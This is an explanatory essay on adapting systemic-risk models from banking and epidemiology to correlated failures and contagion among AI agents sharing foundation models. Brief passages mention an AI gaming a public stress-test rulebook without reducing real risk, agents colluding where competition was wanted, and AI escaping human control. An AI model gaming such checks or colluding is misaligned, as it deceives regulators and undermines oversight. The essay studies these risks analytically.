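# Systemic-risk methods from finance and epidemiology as templates for structural AI risk

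## Systemic risk, structural risk and why testing each part is not enough

Systemic risk is the risk that a large part of a system stops working, rather than just one member. Bank supervisors worry about it because every bank can look sound on its own books while the banking system is fragile. Epidemiologists face a similar problem, since examining a single patient can't show whether an infection will die out or spread widely, which depends on who meets whom. Both fields have built methods for such risks, and researchers now ask how much of that work applies to AI.

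They ask it mostly about AI agents, which are AI models that plan and take actions with tools over many steps, with limited human review. An agent might read a customer's complaint, look up the order, issue the refund and write the email, with nobody checking the steps in between.

Suppose that companies run 1,000 such agents and that each agent fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about 10 agents fail on an ordinary day. The number is between 7 and 13 on roughly three days in four, and a day with no failures happens about once in 63 years. If the agents instead fail only because of a single shared fault, which occurs on 1% of days, the average is still 10 failures a day, but all 1,000 agents fail together on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days.

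Testing one agent at a time cannot distinguish these two systems. In both, a single agent will have three or four bad days a year. Testing all 1,000 separately won't help if the tester keeps only the averages. Comparing pairs of agents reveals the difference, because any two fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days if their failures are independent, and once in 100 days if they share the fault.

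Two systems with the same average number of failures can do different amounts of harm, because staff can cover for ten broken agents out of a thousand every day, but hardly anyone keeps enough spare staff to cover for a thousand at once. If harm added up agent by agent, the two systems would be equally bad. Concern about systemic risk therefore depends on the claim that harm grows faster than the number of failures once the reserves run out. That claim is plausible for payments or hospitals and less so for, say, restaurant recommendations.

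### Common exposure and contagion

Many members of a system can fail at once through common exposure or contagion. Common exposure means that many members depend on the same thing, so one fault hits them together. Contagion means that one member's failure causes another's through a link between them. The 1,000 agents with the shared fault have a common exposure but no contagion, since none of them affects another.

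With AI, the obvious common exposure is a foundation model, a general model on which companies build many products and agents. A bank's fraud checker and a hospital's booking system may run on the same one, though the bank and the hospital have no dealings with each other. The obvious channel for contagion is delegation, in which a person or an agent gives another agent a task and some authority to act. If an agent far down the chain returns a wrong figure, every agent above it may rely on it.

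The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Cutting the links between agents stops errors from spreading but does not fix a fault that all the agents already share. Using a mix of models helps with a fault in one model, but a wrong figure can spread just as easily from one company's model to another's.

Real systems often have both contagion and common exposure. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), written by advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors the financial system as a whole, describes a hub with many spokes, in which many small institutions are exposed to one large one. When the hub comes under stress, so do all the spokes. This looks like contagion if we trace the links and common exposure if we compare the spokes. A provider that serves one foundation model to thousands of customers is in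 much the same position as the hub.

### What finance borrowed, and what its critics made of the loan

Before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, regulators supervised the safety of individual firms (microprudential supervision) but mostly neglected the safety of the financial system as a whole (macroprudential supervision). In *Systemic risk*, May and Arinaminpathy (2009) observed that banks had developed ever more complex ways of managing their own risk without giving similar attention to system-wide risk. In *Rethinking the financial network*, Haldane (2009) grouped financial collapse with power-grid breakdowns and epidemics as network failures.

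*Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the Oxford zoologist Robert May, started from a result that May had published in 1972. He showed that a random assembly of many species, each stable on its own, becomes unstable once *mα*² exceeds 1, where *m* is the average number of links per species and *α* is their average strength. Ecologists had long supposed the opposite, that a food web with more links would be more stable.

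They offered a toy model for banks. It has *N* banks and *N* kinds of asset whose values move independently, and each asset has a small chance *ε* of falling so far that a bank holding nothing else would fail. If each bank holds a different asset, a given bank fails with probability *ε* and all of them fail together with probability *ε*^*N*. If every bank instead spreads its money evenly over all *N* assets, the banks are identical, so they fail together or not at all. The probability that they all fail is then *N*^*N* *ε*^*N* / *N*!, the chance that *N* values, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, average less than *ε*.

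With five banks and an *ε* of 1%, spreading the money cuts the chance that a given bank fails from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 384 million. It also raises the chance that all five fail together from 1 in 10 billion to the same 1 in 384 million, which is 26 times as high.

Haldane and May conclude that when banks hold identical portfolios, each bank is safer but the system is riskier. This is right in their model, but spreading each bank's money across the same assets also prevents nearly all ordinary failures. With these numbers, a total collapse would have to do about 20 million times as much damage as one bank's failure before the identical banks came out worse. The figure is so large because the model assumes that assets move independently, which they tend not to do in a crisis. When assets fall together, each bank loses the protection of diversification but keeps the exposure it shares with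 every other bank. Companies that all adopt one foundation model are in some ways worse placed than the banks, because sharing a model doesn't diversify any company's risk, though it may give them a better model.

Haldane and May's account of the years before the crisis fits the model fairly well. Banks trying to diversify became more alike. They relied on the same wholesale funding (money borrowed in the markets instead of from depositors), bought the same bundles of loans, and managed the resulting risks with the same models of how much they might lose. Each bank's choices made sense for that bank. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, the damage spread through the financial system and into the wider economy.

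Regulators used to aim for the same small probability of failure at every bank, 0.1% for example, whether its collapse would hurt only its owners or cause fifty other banks to fail. Haldane and May proposed instead setting each bank's requirements to equalise the marginal cost of its failure to the system. Large, well-connected banks would then hold bigger reserves, for the same reason that epidemiologists aim prevention at "super-spreaders", the few people who infect many. They also wanted banks to build reserves in booms and draw on them in busts, and regulators to encourage variety among banks. Much of this has since become ordinary policy, at least for reserves. Cecchetti and colleagues count extra capital for systemically important banks, buffers that rise and fall with the credit cycle, and limits on concentrated exposures among the standard tools.

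In the same issue of *Nature*, the physicist Neil Johnson criticized this borrowing from biology in *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*. He wrote that a paper plane explains how real planes fly, but that nobody should board one scaled up to the size of a 747. He made two strong objections. Small changes in what counts as a node, a link or an infection can turn a stable model into an unstable one, so a policy drawn from the model may push in the wrong direction. And in markets, both nodes and links can change almost instantly and on the same timescale, which standard models of food webs and epidemics do not allow for.

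The economist Thomas Lux, replying alongside Johnson, defended the borrowing with some reservations. He thought it absurd to equate banks with predators and prey, but held that similar patterns of connection can produce similar system-wide behaviour in very different fields. He noted that economics had little to offer on the subject because it focused on single optimising firms. He also wanted research on how banks choose their connections.

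Johnson and Lux disagree about whether the connections in a system stay stable long enough for anyone to learn from them. Johnson's position looks stronger for AI agents than it did for banks, because a company can copy an agent, replace its model or connect it to new partners in an afternoon. But Johnson did not address the fact that before 2008 the alternative to a crude model of the system was having no model at all, which supports Lux's position.

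### Structural AI risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) reached a similar conclusion about AI in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They objected to the habit of sorting AI's dangers into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm and on a single actor who should have behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that changing that actor's behaviour would often leave the risk about the same. After an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

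They argued that AI and the situation in which people use it affect each other. AI can change the situation in which people decide. If it made hidden nuclear missiles easier to find, states might feel pressed to strike early in a crisis, even though no AI had malfunctioned and nobody had abused one. The situation can also change the AI. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that erratic braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

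Structural AI risk is the risk of harm arising from how AI systems, people and institutions are arranged and interact, rather than from one faulty or misused system. People often confuse it with systemic risk, which refers to how much of the system fails, not to where the harm comes from. The Uber crash, which killed one person, had structural causes but was not systemic.

Structural risk is hard to define precisely because nearly every accident has incentives somewhere behind it. A forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, includes the objection that a class of risks "where structural causes are especially important" will have vague boundaries. Later writers have extended the idea to slow processes such as gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence in many small steps. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) likewise counts both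 slow erosion, such as social media's part in polarisation, and sudden blackouts as systemic. The paper also argues that the pattern of interactions in a financial collapse will probably not occur in any other field, which is a reason for caution about borrowing from finance.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed classification so far. It sorts failures by what the agents want and what people want from the agents. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as in a market. The paper also lists seven risk factors that can contribute to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems with commitment and trust, emergent agency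 (goals or abilities that only the group has), and multi-agent security.

In one of their experiments, they trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull right to let an ambulance through, and another on Indian conventions, under which drivers pull left. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, and the trained pair failed in 31 of 40. Each trained model was following its own rules, so testing each one separately against those rules would have missed the problem. The experimenters chose conventions that were bound to clash, so the failure rate is not an estimate of how often agents will clash in the real world.

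Hammond and colleagues write that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation, and they call for new ways to evaluate agents together. They use the heading "network effects" both for errors that spread from agent to agent and for failures that agents share because they are alike. This is awkward for readers from finance, because agents can share a fault without being connected, and a regulator who looked for links between them would miss the fault.

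### Five sources of systemic risk, and what AI adds

Cecchetti and colleagues come closest to joining the two literatures, though only for finance. They divide the sources of systemic financial risk into five:

- Liquidity mismatch and information sensitivity. Banks owe money that depositors can demand today and hold loans that they cannot sell quickly, so when people suddenly doubt an asset they had thought safe, they run.
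- Common exposure. Many institutions face the same risk factor, such as a wave of mortgage defaults.
- Interconnectedness. Institutions have claims on each other, in chains, hubs or messier patterns.
- Lack of substitutability. A critical service has very few suppliers. Their example is the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that knocked out millions of Windows machines in July 2024 (they give the year as 2025).
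- Leverage. Institutions fund themselves largely with debt, which feeds booms and deepens busts.

They then list eleven features of AI that can aggravate these sources, in what they call order of importance. The first is the difficulty of monitoring AI systems, followed by the concentration of the market in a few providers, the uniformity of models, excessive trust, and speed. The other six are concealment, malicious use, false output, dependence on past data, unsettled law, and inscrutability. They add two features that AI may acquire later: escape from human control and complete human reliance on it.

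The ranking reflects only how many of the five sources each feature touches. Monitoring difficulties touch all five, while concentration and uniformity touch four each. Cecchetti and colleagues say that they have not judged intensity, and that a feature touching two sources could be more dangerous than one touching four. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from the London School of Economics, cautions that a list of triggers is not an analysis of systemic risk. He narrows the problem to four weaknesses: cyber attacks that hit when the system is already under stress, a model monoculture (most institutions running the same few models), supervisors who are slower than the firms they supervise, and AI-run management of banks' cash, which could speed up a crisis. Uniform models appear on both lists, which is some reason to take them seriously, although neither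 list includes measurements.

The advisers also note that if many institutions rely on one AI model, a flaw in it could make them all fail at once. Traditional stress tests, which work from tables of who owes what to whom, do not capture this well. Overall, the advisers think that existing macroprudential tools will be enough, with refinements. In a shorter policy note, however, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues acknowledge that concentrated providers and uniform models may require fundamental changes beyond the current rules for banks. The second judgement seems safer, since bank capital, the traditional remedy, is least obviously the right one for those two features.

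### Three questions for a borrowed method

In Haldane and May's model, a bank fails when its loss exceeds its capital, and the rest of the model depends on that threshold. An AI agent has no capital. Something else may play the same role, perhaps the number of errors that human reviewers can catch in a day, but researchers would have to show that a system with more of it survives larger shocks. Other quantities look easier to translate. Epidemiologists count the new cases that one case causes, and researchers could conceivably count the agents that one agent's mistake corrupts.

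Dependence on shared AI models is hard to measure. Bank supervisors can compel banks to report their exposures, but AI providers are outside the reach of financial supervisors, as Cecchetti and colleagues note, and a bank may depend on a model through its clients' clients without knowing it. A worse problem, which Danielsson raises, is that a supervisor who runs the same model as the firms shares their blind spot and will be inclined to treat the resulting agreement as evidence that the assessment is correct.

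A measure of financial risk may become less accurate once people act on it, because bankers change their behaviour in response. The measles virus does not change when an epidemiologist estimates how fast it spreads, although the people who carry it may stay at home. Danielsson points out that the rulebook for individual banks is public and fairly fixed, which makes it an unusually good target for an AI to optimise against, and that such an AI could steer a portfolio through a stress test without changing the underlying risk.

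## Correlated failure: many AI systems sharing one fault

The 1,000 agents could all fail independently or all fail together, but most real systems lie between these extremes. Lenders have long dealt with partly correlated failures. Some borrowers default for reasons of their own, such as a divorce or a lost customer, but more default when the economy is weak. The standard model of this mixture comes from Oldrich Vasicek and Michael Gordy, and bank regulators use it to calculate how much capital a bank must hold against its loans.

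### The single-factor model

In the model, every member of a pool has a hidden score and fails if the score falls below a certain line. Member *i*'s score is

*X*ᵢ = √*ρ* · *F* + √(1 − *ρ*) · *Z*ᵢ

Here *F* is a factor that all members share, such as the state of the economy, and *Z*ᵢ is the member's own luck, independent of everyone else's. Both follow the standard normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The correlation between any two members' scores is *ρ*, which lies between 0 and 1. If each member fails with probability *p*, the line is at Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For a failure rate of 1%, the line is at −2.33.

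Now suppose that we know *F*. Only the members' own luck remains uncertain, so they fail independently, each with probability Φ((Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √*ρ* · *F*) / √(1 − *ρ*)). In a very large pool, luck averages out and the share of members that fails is equal to this probability. The share rises as *F* falls. To find the failing share at a bad quantile *q*, we therefore insert a correspondingly bad value of the shared factor, −Φ⁻¹(*q*):

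failing share = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(*p*) + √*ρ* · Φ⁻¹(*q*)) / √(1 − *ρ*) )

Bank regulators set *q* at 99.9%, so Φ⁻¹(*q*) is 3.09. With a failure rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.2, the expression inside Φ is (−2.33 + 0.447 × 3.09) / 0.894 = −1.06, and the failing share is 14.6%.

| Correlation between scores | Average share failing | Share failing on the median day | Share failing on the worst day in 1,000 |
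|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.5% | 14.6% |
| 0.6 | 1% | 0.01% | 54% |

The average is the same in every row, but the median day has fewer failures as the correlation rises. With a correlation of 0.6, a company running 1,000 agents would see no failures on most days but would lose more than half its agents on the worst day in a thousand. If it judged the system by ordinary days, it would think the most dangerous arrangement was the safest.

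Adding members does little to reduce this. At a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the failing share is about 1.8 percentage points with 100 members and 1.5 with 10,000, and it stays at about 1.5 however many more join. If failures were independent, it would fall from 1 point to 0.1 over the same range. A larger pool averages out the factors specific to each member, but not *F*, which all members share.

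For AI agents built on one foundation model, *F* could stand for how badly the model copes with whatever is new that day, such as a form of attack or a change its provider made overnight. Each agent's own luck would cover its instructions, tools and customers.

The correlation in the formula is between hidden scores. With a failure rate of 1% and a score correlation of 0.2, two agents both fail on 0.034% of days, against 0.01% if they were independent. If an engineer recorded whether each agent failed each day, the two records would have a correlation of only 0.024. Yet with the same failure rate and score correlation, about 146 of 1,000 agents fail on the worst day in a thousand.

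The weak point is the assumption of a bell curve. Data on pairs can determine *ρ*, but the size of the tail then depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tests this directly, treating each question as a day and each AI model as a member. All 15 leading models in one pool were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, and on 6 of 200 in a harder set. A single-factor model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted far fewer such cases, even when the pool contained only one AI model from each provider. The paper compares this gap to one in the pricing of bundled loans, where traders needed a higher correlation to price the worst losses than the ordinary ones. The size of the gap is uncertain because there are so few cases, but its direction suggests treating figures such as 14.6% as too low for AI.

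### A loss that does not shrink as the fleet grows

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve, apply this reasoning to AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary monograph that gives their own views, not the Fed's. They use the same threshold rule to determine when an agent falls under an attacker's influence, and they set the probability of this at 3% and the correlation at 0.55. With those values, the formula above implies that in the worst case in a thousand, about 73% of a large fleet would fall under an attacker's influence together.

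In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, a single agent needs the equivalent of $2,245 in reserve to cover its losses at the 99th percentile. The figure falls to $153 per agent in a fleet of 256 independent agents, but only to $782 per agent when all 256 run on the same model. They state that all their numbers are illustrative and not calibrated to any real deployment, so the fivefold difference between the two fleets is not an estimate of the difference in real fleets.

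Their theorem does not depend on those numbers. Each agent's harm has two parts. One is a shared fault, which occurs with probability *p* and then costs every agent an amount *M*, and the other is the agent's own harm, which averages *μ*. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst cases, for example the worst 1%. As the fleet grows, the agents' own harms average out to *μ*, but the shared fault strikes all of them or none. If the fault is rare enough to fit inside the worst 1% of cases, the loss per agent approaches

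*M* · *p* / 0.01 + *μ*

and no increase in the size of the fleet takes it lower. Suppose that the fault occurs on one day in 1,000 and costs each agent 100, while an agent's own mistakes cost 1 a day on average. The expected loss is then 1.1 per agent per day, and the floor is 11. Without the shared fault, the floor would be 1.

The theorem is correct, but its result depends mostly on the assumption that one fault reaches every agent. How often such faults happen and how much of the fleet they reach are empirical questions. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that reducing the floor requires limiting dependence on any single foundation model in advance, but in my example, dividing the fleet among ten models doesn't lower the average loss over the worst 1% of days. If the models have independent faults, each as likely as before, that average is still 11, because faults come ten times as often and each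 causes a tenth of the loss. With a hundred models it falls to about 2.5. The loss from the worst single fault falls from 101 per agent to 11 with ten models. Ten models are therefore worth having if losing the whole fleet for a day is much worse than losing a tenth of it on ten separate days.

For actions that nobody can undo, such as an irrevocable payment, they derive a stronger result, that monitoring does not lower the floor at all. Only taking the dangerous action out of the agents' reach, or reducing the fraction of the fleet that the shared fault can affect, lowers it. This result assumes that monitoring works only after the action has happened, so it does not cover a check that stops a payment before it leaves. They also argue that AI has no equivalent of bank capital, and that agents which defer to one another more under stress can acquire a common factor without sharing a model.

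The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which Cecchetti and colleagues cite as a case of a service with very few suppliers, is also a real case of many systems failing from one shared fault. Windows computers that installed the security firm's faulty update crashed and could not restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 90 minutes, but by then it had disabled 8.5 million machines by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but the effects were much wider than the percentage suggests because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals.

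The CrowdStrike outage was a case of common exposure, not contagion, because no computer passed the fault to another. Computers running CrowdStrike's software on Apple or Linux systems kept working, which supports the case for diversity. But releasing the update to a few machines first would also have contained the damage, without anyone having to buy a different product. CrowdStrike said afterwards that it would release such updates in stages. Staged releases would make sense for AI providers too, because a provider that changes a model on its own servers can alter overnight how every agent using it behaves.

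### Monoculture when nothing goes wrong

A model monoculture can also do harm when no system fails. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even when it is more accurate than the method it replaced.

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does, even though both would make better hires on average if both relied on humans.

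If both firms use the same algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, it would get that evaluator's first choice, unless the other firm had already hired that person. The theorem assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on the same list. A slightly better algorithm may therefore not make up for the loss of an independent opinion.

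Suppose an algorithm is just accurate enough to offset the disadvantage of using the same one as a rival. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm then does equally well with the algorithm or with its own human evaluator. But it would do better if both firms used human evaluators, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind (the theorem also assumes this). If the algorithm is slightly more accurate, both firms strictly prefer it, and both end up worse off than if neither had it.

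The assumptions hold for some standard models of ranking error and fail for others. They always hold in the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. When normally distributed noise blurs each candidate's value, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the result only for the case of three candidates. In another common model, Plackett–Luce, sharing an algorithm has no effect. With a different type of noise and 15 candidates, the second firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

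The losses in their examples are small. In one, welfare (the total quality of the people hired) is about 4% lower than with human evaluators. In another, with three firms, each firm's result falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. The theorem is therefore weak evidence for a large harm, and slightly lower average hiring quality is not systemic risk. It is better evidence that incentives may lead firms to converge on one model even when all of them would be better off if they didn't.

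### How often models make the same mistake

If models from different companies made different mistakes, a market with several providers would have some protection. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using more than 350 language models. They compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, and labelled 450 of the pairs by hand for comparison.

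Accurate models agree because they are usually right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they shared a developer or underlying architecture, or if they were more accurate, whoever made them. On Helm, having the same developer added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between one model from Google and one from the company Writer, but the two agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong,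 so using both would have provided almost no diversity.

This measure has two limits. Some wrong answers are more attractive than others, so models may converge on one because the question is misleading rather than because they have similar training. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong, which matters most for an outage because two failed agents are both out of action even if they failed in different ways. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for both joint failure and matching answers by dividing the number of cases where two models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong.

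Later studies found similar patterns on quite different tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, although that comes from earlier work on other questions. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested seven language models on 64 trading scenarios and found that more capable pairs made more similar trades, even after controlling for whether they shared a provider. Seven models make only 21 overlapping pairs, so I would put more weight on this result's agreement with Kim and colleagues' than on the size or precision of the effect.

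Correlated errors also make it less reliable to use one AI to check another. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

### Does using different models help?

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that ten AI judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, were about as informative as 3.5 independent judges. This matches the standard formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) for *n* judges with an average error correlation of *r*. As *n* grows, the formula approaches 1/*r*, so even a thousand such judges would be less informative than five independent ones. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored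 the judges' shared errors.

Voting runs into the same problem. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the Colombian law questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but majority voting did not always select it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that no rule for combining answers can recover the right one without outside information, but a failed majority vote is not enough to support that claim. Hossain and colleagues found that different voting methods suit different patterns of shared error, so a better rule might recover some of the lost accuracy.

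Adding a different kind of system may help more than adding another model of the same kind, but it doesn't always work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models correlated with those of models built specially for making decisions. People seem to differ more from AI models. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and four AI models on spotting synthetic images in legal evidence. The correlation in which images they got right was 0.66 to 0.84 between any two models, but 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. In finance, *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a design with 21 portfolio-building agents and warns that, if all of them run on one model, the apparent variety may conceal "a single hidden bet". It recommends using several foundation models and adding conventional optimisation programs, whose results do not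 depend on a language model.

The most obvious drawback of diversity is lower accuracy, since a company that avoids the most popular model may have to use a worse one. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, firms made their best hires when each used the latest model from a different company, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random. Among the arrangements that used AI, firms made their worst hires when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

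Uniformity had mixed effects on applicants. When 20 simulated firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job. But when each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they preferred if all the firms used the same model, because several firms wanted the same people and those people could choose.

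Running several models also means testing and securing more of them, and having more days when at least one is faulty. Agents that differ may fail to coordinate, as happened when Hammond and colleagues trained driving agents on opposite rules for letting an ambulance through.

### When shared rules matter more than shared models

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) examines what kind of diversity would protect a stock market in which AI agents manage many people's savings. Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated clients whose agents all trade the same 20 large American shares, with price movements drawn from real returns between 1990 and 2022. Each agent's view of which shares will do well has one part common to all foundation models, one specific to the agent's own model, and one personal to the client.

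Kohli used published estimates of model similarity and market concentration to calculate that the views of millions of clients would be about as varied as those of 2.0 independent investors. Spreading the clients evenly over a very large number of providers would raise that number only to 3.5, because the part common to all models would remain.

Kohli measured the five-day market fall that the agents themselves cause, at the level exceeded in only 1% of cases. With agents managing 5% of the market, this fall was about 1.4%. It grew as agents managed more of the market but not as providers became more concentrated, although one might expect more mass selling when more clients depend on one provider. Replacing one dominant provider with ten equal ones changed the size of the fall by 0.2%, give or take 5%.

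Agents' views about shares mostly move money from one share to another. If every agent likes the same company, they all buy it and sell something else, which crowds them into particular shares but involves little selling of the market as a whole. A market-wide sale requires the agents to cut all their holdings at once, and in the simulation that comes mainly from automatic safety rules. Half the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve their holdings after a 15% loss. Agents on different foundation models still follow these rules, and they calculate volatility from the same prices in the same way.

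The remedies that worked therefore changed the rules rather than the models. Varying the settings from client to client cut the agent-driven fall by 52%, and spreading each trade over five days cut it by 24%. Combining both with a limit on the agents' trading cut it by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. Kohli points out that this qualifies Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion, because reducing dependence on a single model would not have prevented these sales.

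Provider concentration did matter in a different experiment, where Kohli fed a pessimistic error into the agents' forecasts for five days. When the error affected only one provider, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients, and by 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. When the error affected every provider, the market fell by over 1.2% however the clients were distributed. So using different models protects against a fault in one model, as in the CrowdStrike case, but does very little about a mistake that all the models share.

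Kohli's agents follow programmed rules and are not language models, and there is no data yet on real trading by such agents at scale. The result also depends on keeping the safety rules separate from the model. If developers let the foundation model decide when a client should leave the market, a change in one model's judgement could lead all of its clients to sell everything. That would be much more like the pessimistic-error experiment, in which concentration multiplied the damage more than fivefold.

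## Network contagion: losses passed along debts and errors passed along delegated tasks

In the cases so far, many members failed together because they depended on the same model, update or rule. Contagion can spread failure without a shared dependency. If one firm cannot pay its debts, its creditor may be unable to pay a third firm, which then loses money even if it was careful throughout. Economists have a standard method for calculating how far such losses spread, which is a useful starting point for estimating how far an AI agent's mistake spreads when other agents build on its work.

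### What each firm can pay

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, asked how much each firm in a network pays when some cannot pay in full. This is hard to work out because what firm B can pay depends on what firm A pays it, and A may be waiting for money from a firm that B owes.

Their model starts with a table of debts, in which *L*ᵢⱼ is the amount that firm *i* owes firm *j*. Adding up row *i* gives firm *i*'s total debt, *D*ᵢ, and dividing the row by that total gives *Π*ᵢⱼ, the share of its debt that it owes to *j*. Firm *i* also has an amount *e*ᵢ from business outside the network. If it cannot pay everything, its owners get nothing, and its creditors divide what there is in proportion to their claims. Its total payment is therefore

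*p*ᵢ = min( *D*ᵢ , *e*ᵢ + Σⱼ *Π*ⱼᵢ · *p*ⱼ )

which is the lesser of what it owes and what it has, counting the money that other firms pay it. A set of payments that satisfies this equation for every firm at once is a clearing vector. Eisenberg and Noe proved that one always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one. The exceptions are cases like two firms that owe each other 10 and own nothing else. Each could pay the other 10, or neither could pay anything, and both outcomes satisfy the equation.

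The usual solution method works in rounds. The first round assumes that every firm pays in full and finds the firms that would be short of money even then. Those firms default, and the next round recalculates with their reduced payments to find any others that are now short. A firm that defaults in one round can't recover in a later one, because its receipts only go down, so with *N* firms the process ends within *N* rounds. The rounds also separate the causes of failure. Firms that fail in the first round would have failed even if everyone else had paid them, and *Optimal Monitoring and Mitigation of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2014) calls these *first-order defaults*. All later failures are contagion.

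Suppose A owes B 10 and has 4, and B owes C 10 and has 3 of its own. If everyone paid in full, B would have 13 and could pay C, so only A defaults in the first round. A pays 4, so B has 7 and defaults in the second round, paying C 7 instead of 10. C owes nothing, so the process stops.

A pays B 6 less than it owes. B absorbs 3 of this, which is all it would have kept if A had paid in full, and C loses the other 3. The missed payments add up to 9, but the total loss is 6. In this model, links pass losses on and divide them but never make them larger.

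### Links that share losses and links that spread them

If A had owed its 10 to three firms instead of one, and each had capital of 3, each would have lost 2 and none would have failed. More links can therefore make a network safer, but they also let a loss reach more firms.

Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in financial networks*, a Bank of England working paper, described financial networks as "robust-yet-fragile", meaning that contagion is unlikely but can be extremely widespread when it happens. Suppose a bank has lent 20% of its assets in equal amounts to other banks, has capital worth 3% of its assets, and recovers nothing from a borrower that fails. If it has four borrowers, one failure costs it 5% of its assets and makes it insolvent. If it has ten, one failure costs it 2% and it survives, but two failures make it insolvent. Many banks in a densely linked network have borrowers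 in common, so the same two failures can make many of them insolvent at once. Gai and Kapadia warned that the financial system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 was a poor guide to how it would cope with later ones.

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that whether denser lending limits contagion depends on the size of the shock. Suppose ten banks can each lose 3 units before failing, and one loses 20. It absorbs 3 and passes on 17. If all ten banks have lent to one another, the other nine lose about 1.9 each and survive. If the banks form a ring, in which each has borrowed only from the next, the second bank absorbs 3 and passes on 14, the third passes on 11, and the loss runs out after six banks have failed.

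If the first bank instead loses 40, all ten banks fail in both arrangements, because together they can absorb only 30. If the ten were split into two separate groups of five, only five would fail. A dense network is thus the best arrangement for shocks the whole system can absorb and one of the worst for shocks it cannot. *Financial Contagion and Network Structure* (Abduraimova, 2017) reviews several other models that also find that more connections help up to a point and then hurt, or the reverse.

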